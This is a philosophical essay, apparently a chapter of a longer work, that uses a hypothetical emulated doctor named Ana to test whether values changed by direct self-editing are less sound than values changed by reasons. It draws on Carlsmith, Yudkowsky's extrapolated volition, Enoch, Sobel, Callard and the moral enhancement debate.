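A more careful defence of small steps came from a reader of *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. The essay mainly argues against the idea that an idealized self can settle what a person should value. The reader agreed that an idealized self can't define what is good, but thought it a useful guide for people who are too busy with emergencies, or with competing against each other, to work out what is good directly. They could begin with improvements that hardly anyone disputes, such as removing the threat of catastrophe, and let the people living in those better conditions choose the next improvement. Another reader gave the example of someone trying to solve a hard problem while cold and exhausted, who should first warm up and sleep. With more money and time, she might then organise a conference of experts.

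These chains have an advantage over Ana's chain of edits because each step is supposed to put the person taking it in a better position to judge, and that person can see why. An exhausted Ana already accepts that a rested Ana will think more clearly about her distress. She has no similar reason to believe that a less distressed Ana will think more clearly about how much distress a doctor should feel, because the edit may have altered her view on that question.

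The first reader did not claim that the method would work indefinitely. After the obvious repairs, people have to decide which further kinds of idealization are best, and they disagree. Even the early steps involve value judgements, because a person has conflicting desires and a change in her circumstances can strengthen one against another. A year of quiet might make Ana wiser about medicine, but it might also strengthen her curiosity and weaken her loyalty to the ward.

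Errors also accumulate. If each step carries an independent 2 per cent risk of unnoticed damage to the judge, the chance of such damage is about 10 per cent over five steps and about 33 per cent over twenty. Later judges might catch earlier mistakes, but only if the damage has left them able to. This is a reason to take a few well-understood steps and then stop for a while, which is roughly how the reader thought the method would be useful.

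### Extrapolated volition

Ana can consult her idealized self without becoming it. Arbital answers the murder pill with Yudkowsky's theory of extrapolated volition, which extends a person's present way of deciding by adding knowledge, argument and self-knowledge. If a friend asks for orange juice and the refrigerator holds only lemonade, you might bring the lemonade, because he would ask for it if he had looked inside. A man bent on revenge against a rival family might give it up after a long talk about what feuds do to a society. Someone who campaigns against green shoes, sincerely believing that he means well, might stop if he could read a record of his emotions and found mostly resentment of the people who wear them.

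Ana could ask all three kinds of question about her edit. She might learn how calmer doctors treat their patients, think through the best case for staying distressed, and discover that what she really wanted was to go home earlier.

The pill cannot make murder right because, on this theory, a person's word "right" refers to the result of extrapolating the mind she has when she uses it. But if Ana edits her mind, her word "right" then refers to the result of extrapolating the edited mind. She may therefore truly say before the edit that it would take her away from what is right, and truly say afterward that it brought her closer. The disagreement disappears only if extrapolating either mind would give the same result. That might happen after a narrow edit, since a calmer Ana who had all the facts and understood her own motives might decide to turn her distress back up.

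A further difficulty is that some things change people's minds without giving them any reason to. Arbital mentions patterns of rotating pixels that might, in effect, hack a human brain. A search through everything that could change Ana's mind would find such patterns along with the good arguments. Yudkowsky's theory therefore needs conditions that separate valid arguments from things that merely change minds, and he proposes to take these from standards the person herself would endorse. So anyone who hopes to use the theory to tell growth from corruption must already be able to tell them apart when the change comes from an argument.

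The same need for a standard appears in Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, which extends the theory to whole populations. Yudkowsky suggests that if builders could reliably give an extremely advanced AI any goal at all, it should act on what people would want if they knew and understood more, to the extent that most of them would agree. Simply telling the AI to predict what people will believe in a thousand years could go wrong, because by then people might have accidentally put themselves into permanent bliss while trying to modify their own brains. The article concludes that the builders need an abstract description of which kinds of change count as progress, and acknowledges that even "know more" seems to involve value judgements.

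In Arbital's example of a muddled preference, a man prefers onions to pineapple on his pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. A helper could work out what he would ask for once he had learned that his preferences are circular. His answer might depend on how the helper explained this, in which case the helper could fall back on something simpler, such as letting him choose his own topping. That is sensible for pizza, but if Ana's extrapolated view of her own conscience depended on how the question was put, letting her choose would mean returning to her earlier self as judge.

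### Which idealized self?

Extrapolated volition belongs to a family of views that Carlsmith calls idealizing subjectivism. On these views, something is valuable for a person if, and because, an idealized version of her would value it. The idealized Ana's attitudes make the thing valuable for Ana, rather than just being evidence of a value that was there anyway. Carlsmith had long treated some such view as his best guess, so he raises his objections as someone sympathetic to it.

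He begins with an easy case, a robot called Clippy whose program has a slot containing the instruction to make as many paperclips as possible. Its makers could give it more knowledge and intelligence, then check the slot to confirm that its values were unchanged. But they wouldn't need to idealize Clippy to find out what it values, since they could just read the slot. Human desires, habits and beliefs are too tangled for that. An emulation's file wouldn't help much, because it would describe simulated neurons and their connections without stating what Ana cares about. Idealization is supposed to turn the tangle into a coherent set of values, so nobody can test the procedure by checking whether it left those values unchanged.

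A person with full information would make no mistakes about how to get what she wants and would have nothing left to learn from the world. But full information may not be a neutral place to start, because, as Carlsmith points out, no human brain could hold so much. He imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whose favourite world consists of patterns of light bouncing among tiny mirror-like machines. Galaxy Joe cannot explain what is good about it to someone with a human brain, beyond comparing it to happiness and to abstract jazz, and he thinks the best short answer to whether it is conscious is no. The original Joe can choose between that world and one full of happy puppies, and galaxy Joe warns him that choosing the puppies would be a terrible mistake. Galaxy Joe may have seen something precious that Joe cannot see, or he may have become an alien who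 happens to have started out as Joe.

The same doubt arises when we imagine enhancing the minds of other creatures. Few people would decide whether to put down a sick dog by asking what the dog would want if it had a godlike mind. Carlsmith asks why a godlike former human should have authority over a human if a godlike former dog has none over a dog. He presents this more as a source of unease than as a precise objection. But an emulation could actually enhance its own mind to some extent, and it would have to decide at what point to stop trusting the mind it was becoming.

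The order in which a person receives information may also affect the values they end up with. For example, a man might meet a partner who admires the Stoics, move to another state with her, start reading Seneca and make friends with libertarians. If he had met somebody else first, he might now find those same books unconvincing. Carlsmith suspects that order could still matter even for idealized selves who eventually read every book and had every experience.

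The same edits can leave a mind with different values if it makes them in a different order. Suppose Ana's concern for her patients has a strength of 8 and her concern for animals a strength of 1. She plans to cap all her concerns at 4, so that none of them overwhelms her, and to multiply her concern for animals by 6.

| | Concern for patients | Concern for animals |
|---|---|---|
| Before any edit | 8 | 1 |
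| Cap first, then multiply | 4 | 6 |
| Multiply first, then cap | 4 | 4 |

Ana ends up caring more about animals than about her patients if she makes the edits in one order, and equally about both if she makes them in the other. She might also stop halfway, because after making one edit she may no longer want the other. A theory on which she should consult the self at the end of the process has to specify the order of the edits, and she could not work out which order is correct by learning more facts about the world.

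Carlsmith also sees no reason to think that complete knowledge would tell Ana how to weigh her patients against animals if her present knowledge cannot. Philosophers often recommend reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts her general principles and her judgements about particular cases until they fit together. But people can do this in different ways, depending on how much they value a simple theory and how much they trust their intuitions. An idealizing subjectivist can't defend simplicity in ethics as a scientist can, by showing that simple theories tend to be accurate, because on her view there is no separate truth for an ethical theory to be accurate about. Having many copies of a person debate and vote raises the same problem, since somebody has to choose the voting rules.

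Perhaps Ana's own attitudes could determine the procedure. For example, she might trust conclusions she reaches when calm, or admire people with vivid imaginations. This seems to fit subjectivism, but Carlsmith finds several difficulties. Her views about how to reflect may conflict as much as her other values do. It is also unclear why those views should take priority over everything else she cares about. If her favourite method of reflection led her to conclude that she should give up her love for her friends, she might reasonably decide that the method was flawed. And if her present attitudes about procedure settle the matter, she can never be mistaken about them, even though some people would choose procedures that locked in their errors early.

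Ana could instead use her idealized attitudes to choose the procedure, but then she would need to know which idealization to use for that choice. Requiring the resulting self to approve of the procedure that produced it does not help, because someone brainwashed into loving paperclips would be grateful for the brainwashing. Adding checks leads to a regress. If ten copies of Ana thought for a thousand years, and ten more checked each step of their reasoning, she could always ask for a hundred copies, a million years, or another layer of checkers.

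### Why idealize at all?

David Enoch's "Why Idealize?" (2005) raised the more basic objection that people who base value on desire have no good reason to consult idealized desires. Enoch compares idealizing to maintaining a watch. Keeping the battery charged makes sense because the watch is supposed to show the correct time, which does not depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a reading from a failing battery would be as correct as any other. Likewise, if Ana's desires are what make things good for her, it is hard to see why they would need improving. Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) set out this argument and tried to answer it.

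Enoch thinks this leaves subjectivists with a dilemma. They have a natural reason to rely on people's actual desires, but those desires often give absurd results. Idealized desires give better results, but the obvious reason for preferring them is that they are more likely to match what is good independently of anyone's desires, and subjectivists cannot give that reason. Enoch allows one exception, for subjectivists who admit they are revising the ordinary idea of value rather than describing it.

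Sobel replies that desires have to be about something, and that people often have a false picture of what they want. A woman may long to marry her high-school sweetheart without knowing that they would be miserable together. In a sense she wants the marriage she imagines, not the one she would get. Idealization corrects the picture. Sobel compares it to a careful test of which ice cream a person likes best. The testers have the taster clear her palate between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry each time, and vary the order. They can do this without any idea which flavour ought to win, so their precautions do not depend on a correct answer independent of her taste.

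Sobel confines his argument to what is good for a person, and he uses the ice cream example only to show that a subjectivist can have a principled reason to idealize. I think most readers would grant that it shows this for choices that leave the chooser's tastes unchanged. Self-editing is different because the chooser changes along with the options. An edited copy could show Ana how it treats patients, but not how it feels to care less. To learn that, she would have to make the edit herself, and she would then judge what she had learned with her edited concerns.

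Critics of full information had noticed a related problem with ordinary experience. In the 1980s and 1990s several philosophers, including David Velleman, Don Loeb and Connie Rosati, doubted that one person could accurately grasp every life open to her. Rosati's "Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good" (1995) is a standard source for the worry that no single point of view could take in all those lives. Sobel had raised the problem himself, with the example of a first kiss. Someone who has already tried many possible kisses can no longer find out what any of them would have been like as the first, because she can't clear away her earlier experiences the way an ice-cream taster rinses her mouth between flavors.

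An emulation partly escapes this problem. It could restore a snapshot of itself from before its first kiss and try a different one, as often as it liked, or it could send copies of itself into separate lives. Each copy would then know what one life is really like. Someone would still have to compare the copies' reports, and if that person merged all the memories into one mind, none of the kisses would be the first for that mind.

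The philosopher Dale Dorsey thinks that both the critics and the defenders of idealization have overlooked how many different roles it can play in a subjectivist theory. Ana's case shows two of them. One is correcting her beliefs about what the edit would do, which is useful whatever theory of value is true. The other is deciding which of her concerns should survive the edit, and the examples of the sweetheart and the ice cream don't help much with that.

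### Idealized selves as advisers

If idealizing a person can produce many different selves, those selves might still agree on what matters, as Carlsmith allows. Whether there are moral facts for them to converge on is a separate question. Carlsmith also thinks he could tolerate a good deal of disagreement. His idealized selves may argue endlessly over things he cannot understand, but hardly any of them will want to spend their lives eating bricks or torturing cats. Their near-unanimous opposition gives him a reason not to do these things, even if no single idealized self has the authority to settle everything else.

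Where the idealized selves disagree, somebody has to choose. One suggestion is to prefer the one that keeps the most of the person's present values. But the choice could depend on whether people count values by number, by strength or by how long the person has held them. It is also odd to favour closeness to the present self when the reason for idealizing was that the present self is often mistaken. Another suggestion is to let the idealized selves vote. That might favour moderate options, as elections sometimes do, but an emulation that could create the voters could create enough of one kind to decide the result.

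Some subjectivists therefore give the choice back to the actual person. She considers the people she could become with more knowledge and better reasoning, and decides which of them to treat as an authority. If Ana had begun to care about animals, she might find that one idealized self stays on the ward and gives up meat, another leaves medicine to become a vet, and a third burns down slaughterhouses. All three could be well informed and consistent, but Ana, who is neither, has to choose among them. This fits how thoughtful people sometimes make large decisions, by asking who they want to be. The obvious objection is that the least informed of these selves makes the choice. This is in effect prior endorsement again, improved by having the earlier self first consider a wide range of possible later selves.

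Carlsmith reaches a similar position and accepts its implication that a person must at some point partly create herself, by making choices that no existing standard dictates. If she always tried to match what a better version of herself would choose, she would never find a version that simply chooses, because each would defer to another. A friend of Carlsmith's was upset by the thought that his idealized self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that the friend could refuse to follow that self. If he learned that he would become a villain under conditions he had thought ideal, that would be one more fact for him to respond to. Carlsmith says he has not worked out how such choices can avoid being arbitrary. This is a serious gap for anyone who wants to tell growth from corruption, because an emulation that deleted its conscience could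 also say that it was creating itself.

Despite these objections, consulting an idealized self still works fairly well as a rule of thumb. The advice is most trustworthy when the idealization is modest. Carlsmith often imagines a ghostly version of himself that can visit any place or time and never gets tired, but is not much cleverer than he is. He trusts this ghost more because he can understand it. His confidence gradually fades when he imagines the ghost building whole civilizations of ghosts and altering their minds.

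A person can only imagine such advisers, but an emulation could run some of them. Setting aside what she would owe to the copies, Ana could give fifty of them a year to think about her edit, with the same library but a different reading order for each. If 48 opposed dulling her concern for her patients, she would have a strong reason to leave it alone. If they split 27 to 23 over animals, she would know that the answer depended heavily on the order of her reading. Even a unanimous result could be wrong, because all fifty would start with Ana's blind spots, and some of those might survive any amount of reading. She would also need to choose the library carefully, since the copies might agree only because they had all read the same clever propaganda.

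## Are values changed by reasons sounder than values changed by direct editing?

Propaganda is worrying because it can change what people value without giving them a good reason to change. An argument seems different. If Ana reads that lame chickens will choose feed with a painkiller in it, she can ask whether the experiment was sound and what else might explain the result. If the answers are bad, she can leave her values unchanged. If she instead edits herself to respond more strongly to animals in pain, the change doesn't depend on anything she knows about chickens. This suggests that argument and experience change values through a person's own judgement, whereas a direct intervention acts on the brain or its emulation without involving that person's reasoning.

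Focquaert and Schermer (2015) point out in *Moral Enhancement: Do Means Matter Morally?* that changing the mind also changes the brain, and vice versa. This makes it hard to distinguish arguments from edits by saying that arguments change the mind and edits change the brain. Talk therapy works through a patient's thoughts, but it also rewires her brain. Deep brain stimulation acts on her brain through electrodes inside the skull and alters her thoughts as a result. Neurofeedback, in which she watches a display of her own brain activity and learns to shift it, falls somewhere between.

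Reading and direct editing are physically almost the same in an emulation. When Ana reads a book, her software changes the numbers that represent the connections between her simulated neurons, and editing herself changes some of the same numbers. Suppose a copy of Ana spends a year reading about animals and comes to care about them. A technician then compares the copy with a backup from before that year and writes all the differences into the backup. The two Anas now match in every detail, including the memory of reading, although the backup changed in a single step.

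The second Ana's concern for animals still depends on whether the arguments were good. If they had been bad, the first copy would probably have finished the year unmoved, and the technician would have had no new concern to transfer. In this respect, her overnight edit is more like reading than like turning up an emotion.

### Would a bad argument have worked as well?

Fischer and Ravizza's *Responsibility and Control* (1998) offers a better way to draw the distinction. They argue that people are responsible for what they do when they act from a process of their own that responds to reasons. In Focquaert and Schermer's summary, a person must be able to recognise reasons, including some moral ones, and to act on them. An addict who sees that drugs are driving away her family recognises a reason to stop. She can also act on a reason if she would give up drugs when their price rose.

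The account is about actions, but it adapts easily to values. A change in values is reasons-responsive if it would not have happened had the considerations behind it been bad. Ana's change is reasons-responsive if she would not have started to care about animals had the studies she read been fraudulent.

People can only guess at the answer, because nobody can read a book for the first time twice. An emulation could find out. Leaving aside what she would owe to the copies, Ana could restore forty of them from before she read the studies. She could give twenty the real results and twenty a version in which the animals showed no sign of pain, and then calculate

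responsiveness = P(change given good considerations) ÷ P(change given bad ones).

If 16 copies in the first group come to care about animals and only 4 in the second do, the ratio is 4, and Ana's change is some evidence that she had good grounds. If the numbers are 16 and 15, the ratio is about 1.07, so the studies made hardly any difference, and perhaps the photographs caused the change. An edit that turns up the emotion would make all forty copies care about animals, so the ratio would be 1.

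This test works well for facts, because everyone can agree on what a fraudulent study is. A bad version of a moral premise is much harder to produce. If Ana's argument relies on the claim that pain matters no matter who feels it, she has to decide what a bad version of that claim would be before she can test whether she would have resisted it.

Suppose the hospital that runs Ana has written a program that will install a concern for animals on Friday if she has not developed one by then. She reads the studies and begins to care on Thursday, so the program never runs. She would have ended up caring even if the studies had been worthless, because the program would have run, but in fact her own reasoning changed her. Pugh (2017), in *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle*, notes that cases like this, which philosophers associate with Harry Frankfurt, can motivate Fischer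 and Ravizza's focus on the process that actually led to an action. So we should ask how Ana's reading would have affected her if the studies had been worthless and the program had been switched off.

A person can also respond to some reasons but not others. Fischer and Ravizza argue that some psychopaths are less responsible for what they do because they do not respond to moral reasons. After lowering her distress, Ana might respond well to evidence about drug doses but hardly at all to the fact that a patient is frightened. An edit can therefore make a person less responsive to reasons even if she had good reasons for making it.

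### The dispute over moral enhancement

Philosophers have debated a similar question about drugs. Moral enhancement usually means using biomedical technology to give people better motives, and Thomas Douglas defended a modest version of it in *Moral Enhancement* (2008). He imagined a man called Smith who will have some bad motives unless he takes a pill that weakens one of his emotions. The pill has no side effects and nobody forces Smith to take it, and Douglas argued that taking it is morally permissible.

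*Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation* (Douglas, 2011) gives a more realistic example. James, a judge, grew up among racists. He knows that emotional reactions from his childhood still make him harsher towards African-American defendants, and a drug would weaken those reactions.

John Harris, a philosopher who generally favours human enhancement, would not mind a drug that reduced prejudice by helping people to think more clearly. But he objects to a drug that acts directly on the emotion, because he thinks it threatens the freedom to do wrong. He thinks the ability to be good is worthless unless people are also free to be bad, and he quotes the line in Milton's *Paradise Lost* in which God says that he made human beings "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall".

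Douglas replies that this depends on what the drug does. If it gave someone a powerful desire to donate to charity, the desire might act as a blind force that limits her true self. But James's bias is already a blind force, so removing it makes him freer to judge fairly. It is hard to see how removing it makes him less free to judge unfairly. Douglas adds that losing some freedom to do wrong may be worth it, as when a bystander stops a murder.

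The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argue in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2013) that Harris's objection fails whatever free will turns out to be. If people can be free even though earlier causes fully determine what they do, a drug can cause someone to do what she thinks is right without making her less free. If freedom requires that nothing fully determine her choices, her freedom will limit how well the drug can work. The second half of this argument seems weaker for an emulation, because an editor with access to every simulated neuron might be able to remove that freedom along with the temptation.

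Persson and Savulescu also imagine a "God Machine" that changes people's minds only when they are about to do something seriously wrong. They think someone who never tries to do such a thing is still responsible for her good behaviour, even though the machine would have stopped her from behaving badly. On Pugh's reading, Harris denies this because he thinks responsibility requires a person's choice to make a difference to the world, and the machine would have ensured the good act anyway. This is a demanding condition, since Ana's concern for animals on Thursday seems to be her own achievement regardless of what the hospital had planned for Friday.

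Harris has another argument that does not depend on the freedom to do wrong. *What Do We Have to Lose?* (2019) reports his view that a moral decision has to come from a rational process with standards of evidence and justification. A drug might make the world less violent without anyone making a moral decision. *Smarter Than Thou, Holier Than Thou* (2018) quotes him as saying that people who claim to act morally must be ready to defend their view, and that "I just felt like it" is never enough. If Ana could say only that she feels strongly about chickens, she would have no answer to a colleague who had edited himself to feel nothing.

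Harris also doubts that direct methods would work on prejudice, because he thinks it usually rests on false beliefs that education could correct. Douglas answers that a treatment can work without removing the cause. Painkillers relieve pain without curing the injury, and therapists can reduce a fear of spiders through gradual exposure without correcting any beliefs about them. This seems right, but a man who lost his aversion to a group and still believed lies about it would have improved only partly.

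Douglas takes Harris's warning about moral decline more seriously. The same emotion can help in one setting and do harm in another. Strong sympathy for victims, for example, may motivate valuable charitable work but make a judge unfair. People may also use the technology to serve bad moral beliefs. Douglas points out that Heinrich Himmler, who believed that morality required him to suppress his sympathy for Jews, might have regarded doing so as a moral improvement. In 1969 the physiologist José Delgado published a book about changing behaviour by stimulating the brain electrically, a technique he hoped would make people less cruel. Within months other scientists were recommending it for putting down civil rights riots.

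Douglas concludes that these dangers call only for caution, since nobody has shown that such attempts typically make people worse. But the Himmler example also shows that an edit can remove a safeguard against bad arguments. When someone follows a bad argument towards cruelty, his remaining sympathy may make him hesitate and look for the mistake. If he deletes that sympathy as soon as he accepts the argument, he loses one of the few things that might have shown him he was wrong.

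### Do the means matter in themselves?

The philosopher Neil Levy thinks the means of changing a mind are irrelevant to whether the change is morally acceptable, and that what matters is how the change affects the person. He states this parity principle in *Cognitive Enhancement*, a talk at Oxford (Levy 2016). He had earlier argued, in *Rethinking neuroethics in the light of the extended mind thesis*, that parts of a person's mind can lie outside her skull, so a change is not especially troubling just because it happens inside. Readers who doubt that a notebook could be part of someone's mind may still accept this argument when it is applied to an emulation, whose memories and notes could sit on the same disk.

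People often change their emotions directly in ordinary life. In one of Douglas's examples, a man thinks he ought to care more about the global poor but cannot feel much sympathy. He sets his television to flash disturbing images of poverty too briefly for him to notice, and his sympathy grows. In another, a man who keeps cheating on his partners avoids places that tempt him. Neither method corrects a mistaken belief, yet Douglas doubts that either is wrong.

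Harris says these methods differ from a drug because the person uses them deliberately, with an understanding of cause and effect. Pugh replies that someone who chooses to take a drug can have the same understanding. He also points out that the thinking in Harris's examples goes into the decision to use the method, and would be missing if somebody else switched on the television. Pugh's own example is a shade of pink that a naval correctional unit once painted its holding cells after studies suggested it reduced aggression. If the colour works, it does so without giving the prisoners anything to think about.

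Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel defend the distinction between direct and indirect interventions. In *Crimes Against Minds* (2014), they say that an indirect influence, such as an argument, reaches a person through her own mental processes and leaves her more control over the result. They think people have a right to mental self-determination, which rules out direct interventions without consent. Focquaert and Schermer report that Bublitz and Merkel also accept that informed consent can justify direct interventions within limits.

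Levy answers that an influence can pass through someone's psychology and still leave her with little control, while a direct intervention can be harmless. He adds that indirect influences threaten autonomy far more often and more deeply than direct ones, so the distinction isn't useful even as a rule of thumb. This is plausible in a world where advertising is far more common than brain surgery. It would be less plausible for emulations, which might find making an edit as easy as watching an advertisement.

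Focquaert and Schermer take a position between these views. They think the means of changing a person matter when those means make the person passive. A patient who has therapy for her anger must spend months practising what she learns. If she notices that she is also losing her spontaneity, she can stop, or keep some changes and resist others. Brain stimulation works without her help and may change her before she can consider whether she likes the result. Some patients do not notice the change. Focquaert and Schermer therefore recommend counselling before and after treatment, and help from other people in spotting changes the patient has missed.

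An emulation could build some of these safeguards into an edit. Ana might spread a change over fifty evenings and pause whenever a colleague raised a concern. This would give her more chances to object, although it would not guarantee that she used them well. Effort does not show that a person is exercising her judgement either. Recruits to a cult may work hard to acquire its values, and much of that work may be learning to ignore their doubts.

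### Installing a value and improving judgement

The parity principle still allows an important distinction between edits that install a particular value and edits that improve a person's ability to judge for herself. If Ana is exhausted, restoring her alertness does not give her a particular view about animals. If she panics whenever she considers that she may have treated them badly, reducing the panic may let her finish the thought. *Towards a systematic evaluation of moral bioenhancement* (2022) discusses Owen Schaefer's proposal to improve how people reason without committing them to specific beliefs. It also quotes Brian Earp and colleagues, who want a drug to help with moral learning without determining what people learn.

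A test can help distinguish edits that install a value from edits that improve judgement. Suppose Ana makes the same edit to forty copies of a mind before any of them has read anything about animals. If all forty wake up caring about animals, the edit has installed a value. If they wake up undecided and later respond more accurately to good and bad arguments, it has improved their judgement.

Many edits will change values partly by making a mind more sensitive to reasons and partly by altering the values directly. *Normal Human Variation* describes a study of citalopram, a common antidepressant that raises levels of the chemical messenger serotonin. People who took it were less likely to approve of harming or killing one person to save a larger number. The drug gave them no new argument. It may have made them more sensitive to a good reason against harming people, or it may simply have strengthened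 an aversion. To tell which, we would need to know how much weight the aversion deserves.

Ana's distress raises the same problem. It may be how she notices that a patient is frightened, even if she thinks of it as noise that interferes with her work. Comparing her with a calmer copy would partly test this. If the copy recognises frightened patients as quickly as she does and responds to them as well, her distress was probably more of an obstacle than a source of insight. If the copy misses them, the edit has made it worse at seeing reasons it still says it accepts.

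Focquaert and Schermer do not count good behaviour alone as moral enhancement. Making a psychopath more fearful might prevent crimes without helping him understand why they are wrong, and Focquaert and Schermer call this behaviour control. Reducing the impulsivity of someone who already understands would count as moral enhancement, because it would let him act on reasons he accepts. *Rage against the authority machines* (2024), a paper on the design of artificial moral advisers, likewise holds that following advice cannot by itself make someone a better moral agent. By that standard, Ana would not grow morally by obeying an adviser that told her to protect animals, even if the advice was correct.

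Edits to motives may also have unintended effects. Fabiano (2018), in *Probing the risks of moral enhancement*, gives the example of a drug that makes individuals more co-operative but might also make them more loyal to their own group, and so increase conflict between groups. He argues that changes to motivation tend to reinforce themselves and be hard to reverse. Someone who makes herself more alert can still decide that this was a mistake, but that may be harder if she makes herself more partisan and sees every objection as an attack on her side.

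A person can also have a reason to make an edit that is not a reason for the value it installs. If someone offers Ana a million pounds to believe that the Moon is hollow, she has a reason to acquire the belief but no evidence that it is true. Similarly, lying awake at night gives her a reason to reduce her distress, but does not show that her patients' suffering matters less than she thought. If she installs a concern for animals to please a vegetarian friend, her friend's pleasure is not what makes animal suffering bad.

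Sometimes the argument that convinces someone of a value is also their reason for making the edit. Ana may have studied the evidence and concluded that animals matter, yet still feel nothing when she sees one in pain, so she edits herself to care. Persson and Savulescu say in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016) that improving moral motivation presupposes reasoned judgement rather than opposing it. In Ana's case, the edit itself bypasses her reasoning, but she would not have made it if the argument had been bad, so the change as a whole is reasons-responsive.

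Suppose Ana's new concern extends to mussels, and later research convinces her they feel nothing. If she had come to care by reading, her concern might fade, although people often keep their attitudes long after they have lost their reasons for them. If an edit had fixed the strength of her concern, it could not fade. Ana could make the edit expire after a year unless she reviewed the evidence and renewed the edit. The review would be more reliable if it included people who had not made the same edit.

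### Persuasion that would work for any content

All these tests require somebody to say which reasons are good. Carlsmith considers a criterion that seems to avoid this. It counts against any method of persuasion that would have worked whatever its content. The examples are a fiery orator called Bob and a complicated pattern of pixels, either of which could convince a person of anything.

An emulation could apply this criterion quite easily. One copy of Ana could hear Bob argue that animals matter while another heard him argue that they don't. If both were convinced, she would know to distrust Bob without deciding whether animals matter.

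Carlsmith sees some truth in the criterion, but he gives cases that count against it. People grow attached to their home towns and families, and most would have become just as attached to a different town or family if they had grown up in it. These attachments depend very little on the merits of the particular town or family, but few people regard them as the result of brainwashing.

One possible defence of such attachments is that they don't rest on comparing merits. A woman who loves her home town need not think it better than every other, and can accept that she would have loved a different town had she grown up there. Her love may still respond to other kinds of reasons, and might fade if her neighbours drove out her friends or if she discovered that her happiest memories of the place were false. The criterion gives the wrong answer here because it depends only on how the attachment began.

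The criterion also lets some suspicious influences through. Carlsmith imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. An altruist learns that it would convert him too. He suspects that it would brainwash him, but after reading it he would say that it had shown him a more compelling way to live. The novel's power may depend entirely on its content. If the same author could not write an equally effective novel in favour of altruism, the criterion gives the altruist no reason to avoid the book.

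Reasons-responsiveness does a little better, because it directs attention to what the novel shows. Perhaps the novel convinces the reader that much of his generosity comes from fear of being disliked. He could ask his friends whether that is true and, if they persuaded him that it wasn't, see whether the novel still influenced him as much. But the novel might give him no new belief to check. It might only make selfishness look splendid, and then the dispute would be about whether splendour is a reason to be selfish.

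Carlsmith's other case, which Carl Shulman suggested to him, is a machine that produces bliss. People who spend time in it tend to conclude that such experiences are the highest good, because their brains receive an extremely strong reward signal. The signal is the same kind they get from travel, good food or love. Someone who now cares more about other things knows that the machine would change his mind. The machine may give him an addiction he will be glad to have, or show him how good these experiences really are.

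An emulation could vary the strength of the signal while keeping the rest of the experience the same. If its devotion rose and fell with the signal, we would know that the signal caused the devotion. A hedonist, who thinks only pleasure is good in itself, would say that a stronger signal means more pleasure and therefore a better reason for devotion. Somebody who values friendship for its own sake would disagree. The experiment could not settle their argument, because they would agree about everything it measured.

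Carlsmith connects this difficulty to the lack of an independent standard. When Bob convinces people that two plus two is five, we can appeal to arithmetic. If value depends on a person's attitudes, there may be no similar fact about whether egoism or bliss is the best way to live. Tests of persuasion can still expose false evidence and bad logic, which cause much of what goes wrong when people change their minds.

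### Reasons that a person only half grasps

So far, the reasonable person has understood her reason before her values changed. This leaves out a common kind of growth. In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard describes a student who takes a music appreciation class because she wants to value music more. She sees enough in music to have a reason to sign up, but she doesn't yet appreciate it fully, so she still needs the class.

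Callard answers that the student has a partial grasp of a value and is trying to grasp it better. She may need the prospect of a good grade, or a treat she has promised herself, to get through a long symphony. But she knows that these are poor reasons for listening to music, and she hopes to replace them with better ones. Callard calls such reasons proleptic, meaning that they anticipate reasons the person does not yet fully have. Aspiration is the work of acquiring a value in this way. It differs from ambition, in which a person pursues something whose value she can already grasp, such as the admiration she would get for seeming cultured.

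This changes the problem that Paul raised about transformative experience. Paul's chooser makes a single decision without knowing what the result will be like, whereas Callard's student makes a long series of efforts, each of which may improve her grasp of music a little. If she falls asleep during the slow movement, she takes this as a sign that she is missing something and tries again.

Ana might aspire to care about animals before she could justify doing so. A visit to a farm might leave her with a vague sense that she has overlooked something. She might then spend more time there, learn to tell a frightened animal from a calm one, and find that some of her first impressions were sentimental. An edit that gave her the finished concern overnight would skip this learning and correction. An edit that improved her attention, so that she could watch a flock of hens for an hour without getting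 bored, might help her aspire, as glasses help someone learn to paint.

Somebody could also work towards a bad value in the same spirit. A recruit to a violent movement may vaguely feel that there is something noble in it and blame his remaining disgust on his own immaturity. His situation may feel to him much like the music student's. Callard's account explains how it can be rational to pursue a value one does not yet understand, but it gives the recruit no easy way to find out that he is pursuing the wrong one.

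A reasons test can still help if we apply it to the whole process. Suppose the teacher had played random notes all year and praised them as masterpieces. If the student would have come to love those too, her new taste probably reflects a wish to please the teacher. If she would have become bored or suspicious, the music itself helped change her taste. For the recruit, we can ask whether anything he might discover about the movement would make him leave, and whether its leaders let him look for it.

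### Ana's four cases

Applied to Ana, the test does not simply favour reflection over editing.

| Change | Reason behind it | Does it support the new value? |
|---|---|---|
| She cares less about suffering, by reflection | Her distress does her patients no good | No, it supports only being calmer |
| She cares less about suffering, by edit | Her distress keeps her awake | No |
| She cares about animals, by reflection | She finds evidence of pain and no good reason to ignore it | Yes |
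| She cares about animals, by edit | It depends on why she made the edit | Only if she had already concluded that animals matter |

The Ana who changed over years of reflection began with an argument that she should feel less distress, and she would not have trained herself to stay calm if she had thought the argument was bad. But the argument did not imply that her patients' suffering mattered less. She came to care less about it as a side effect of the training. In that respect she is no better off than the Ana who lowered her distress in one evening, though she had more time to notice what was happening.

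Ana might instead lose her concern because of an argument that does address its value. If she would have rejected the argument had she found a flaw in it, her change could count as reasons-responsive. People who thought she had become worse would then have to argue with her about suffering itself.

The edit that makes Ana care about animals is the hardest case if she makes it on a whim and looks for reasons afterwards. Her new sympathy might make weak arguments seem strong, but it might also lead her to notice good evidence she used to ignore. She could test this by giving real and fraudulent studies to copies of herself with and without the edit. If the edited copies believed every study that favoured animals, the edit would have biased her. If they accepted the real studies and rejected the fraudulent ones, while the unedited copies dismissed both, she would have some evidence that the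 edit had improved her judgement, even though she had no good reason for making it.

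## Does it matter how a value was acquired and who controlled the process?

Suppose the hospital had switched Ana off one night and strengthened her response to animals in pain. She might have made the same edit herself on a whim, so it would affect her judgement of the studies in the same way. But she could now complain that the new concern was the hospital's rather than hers, however well it stood up to the evidence.

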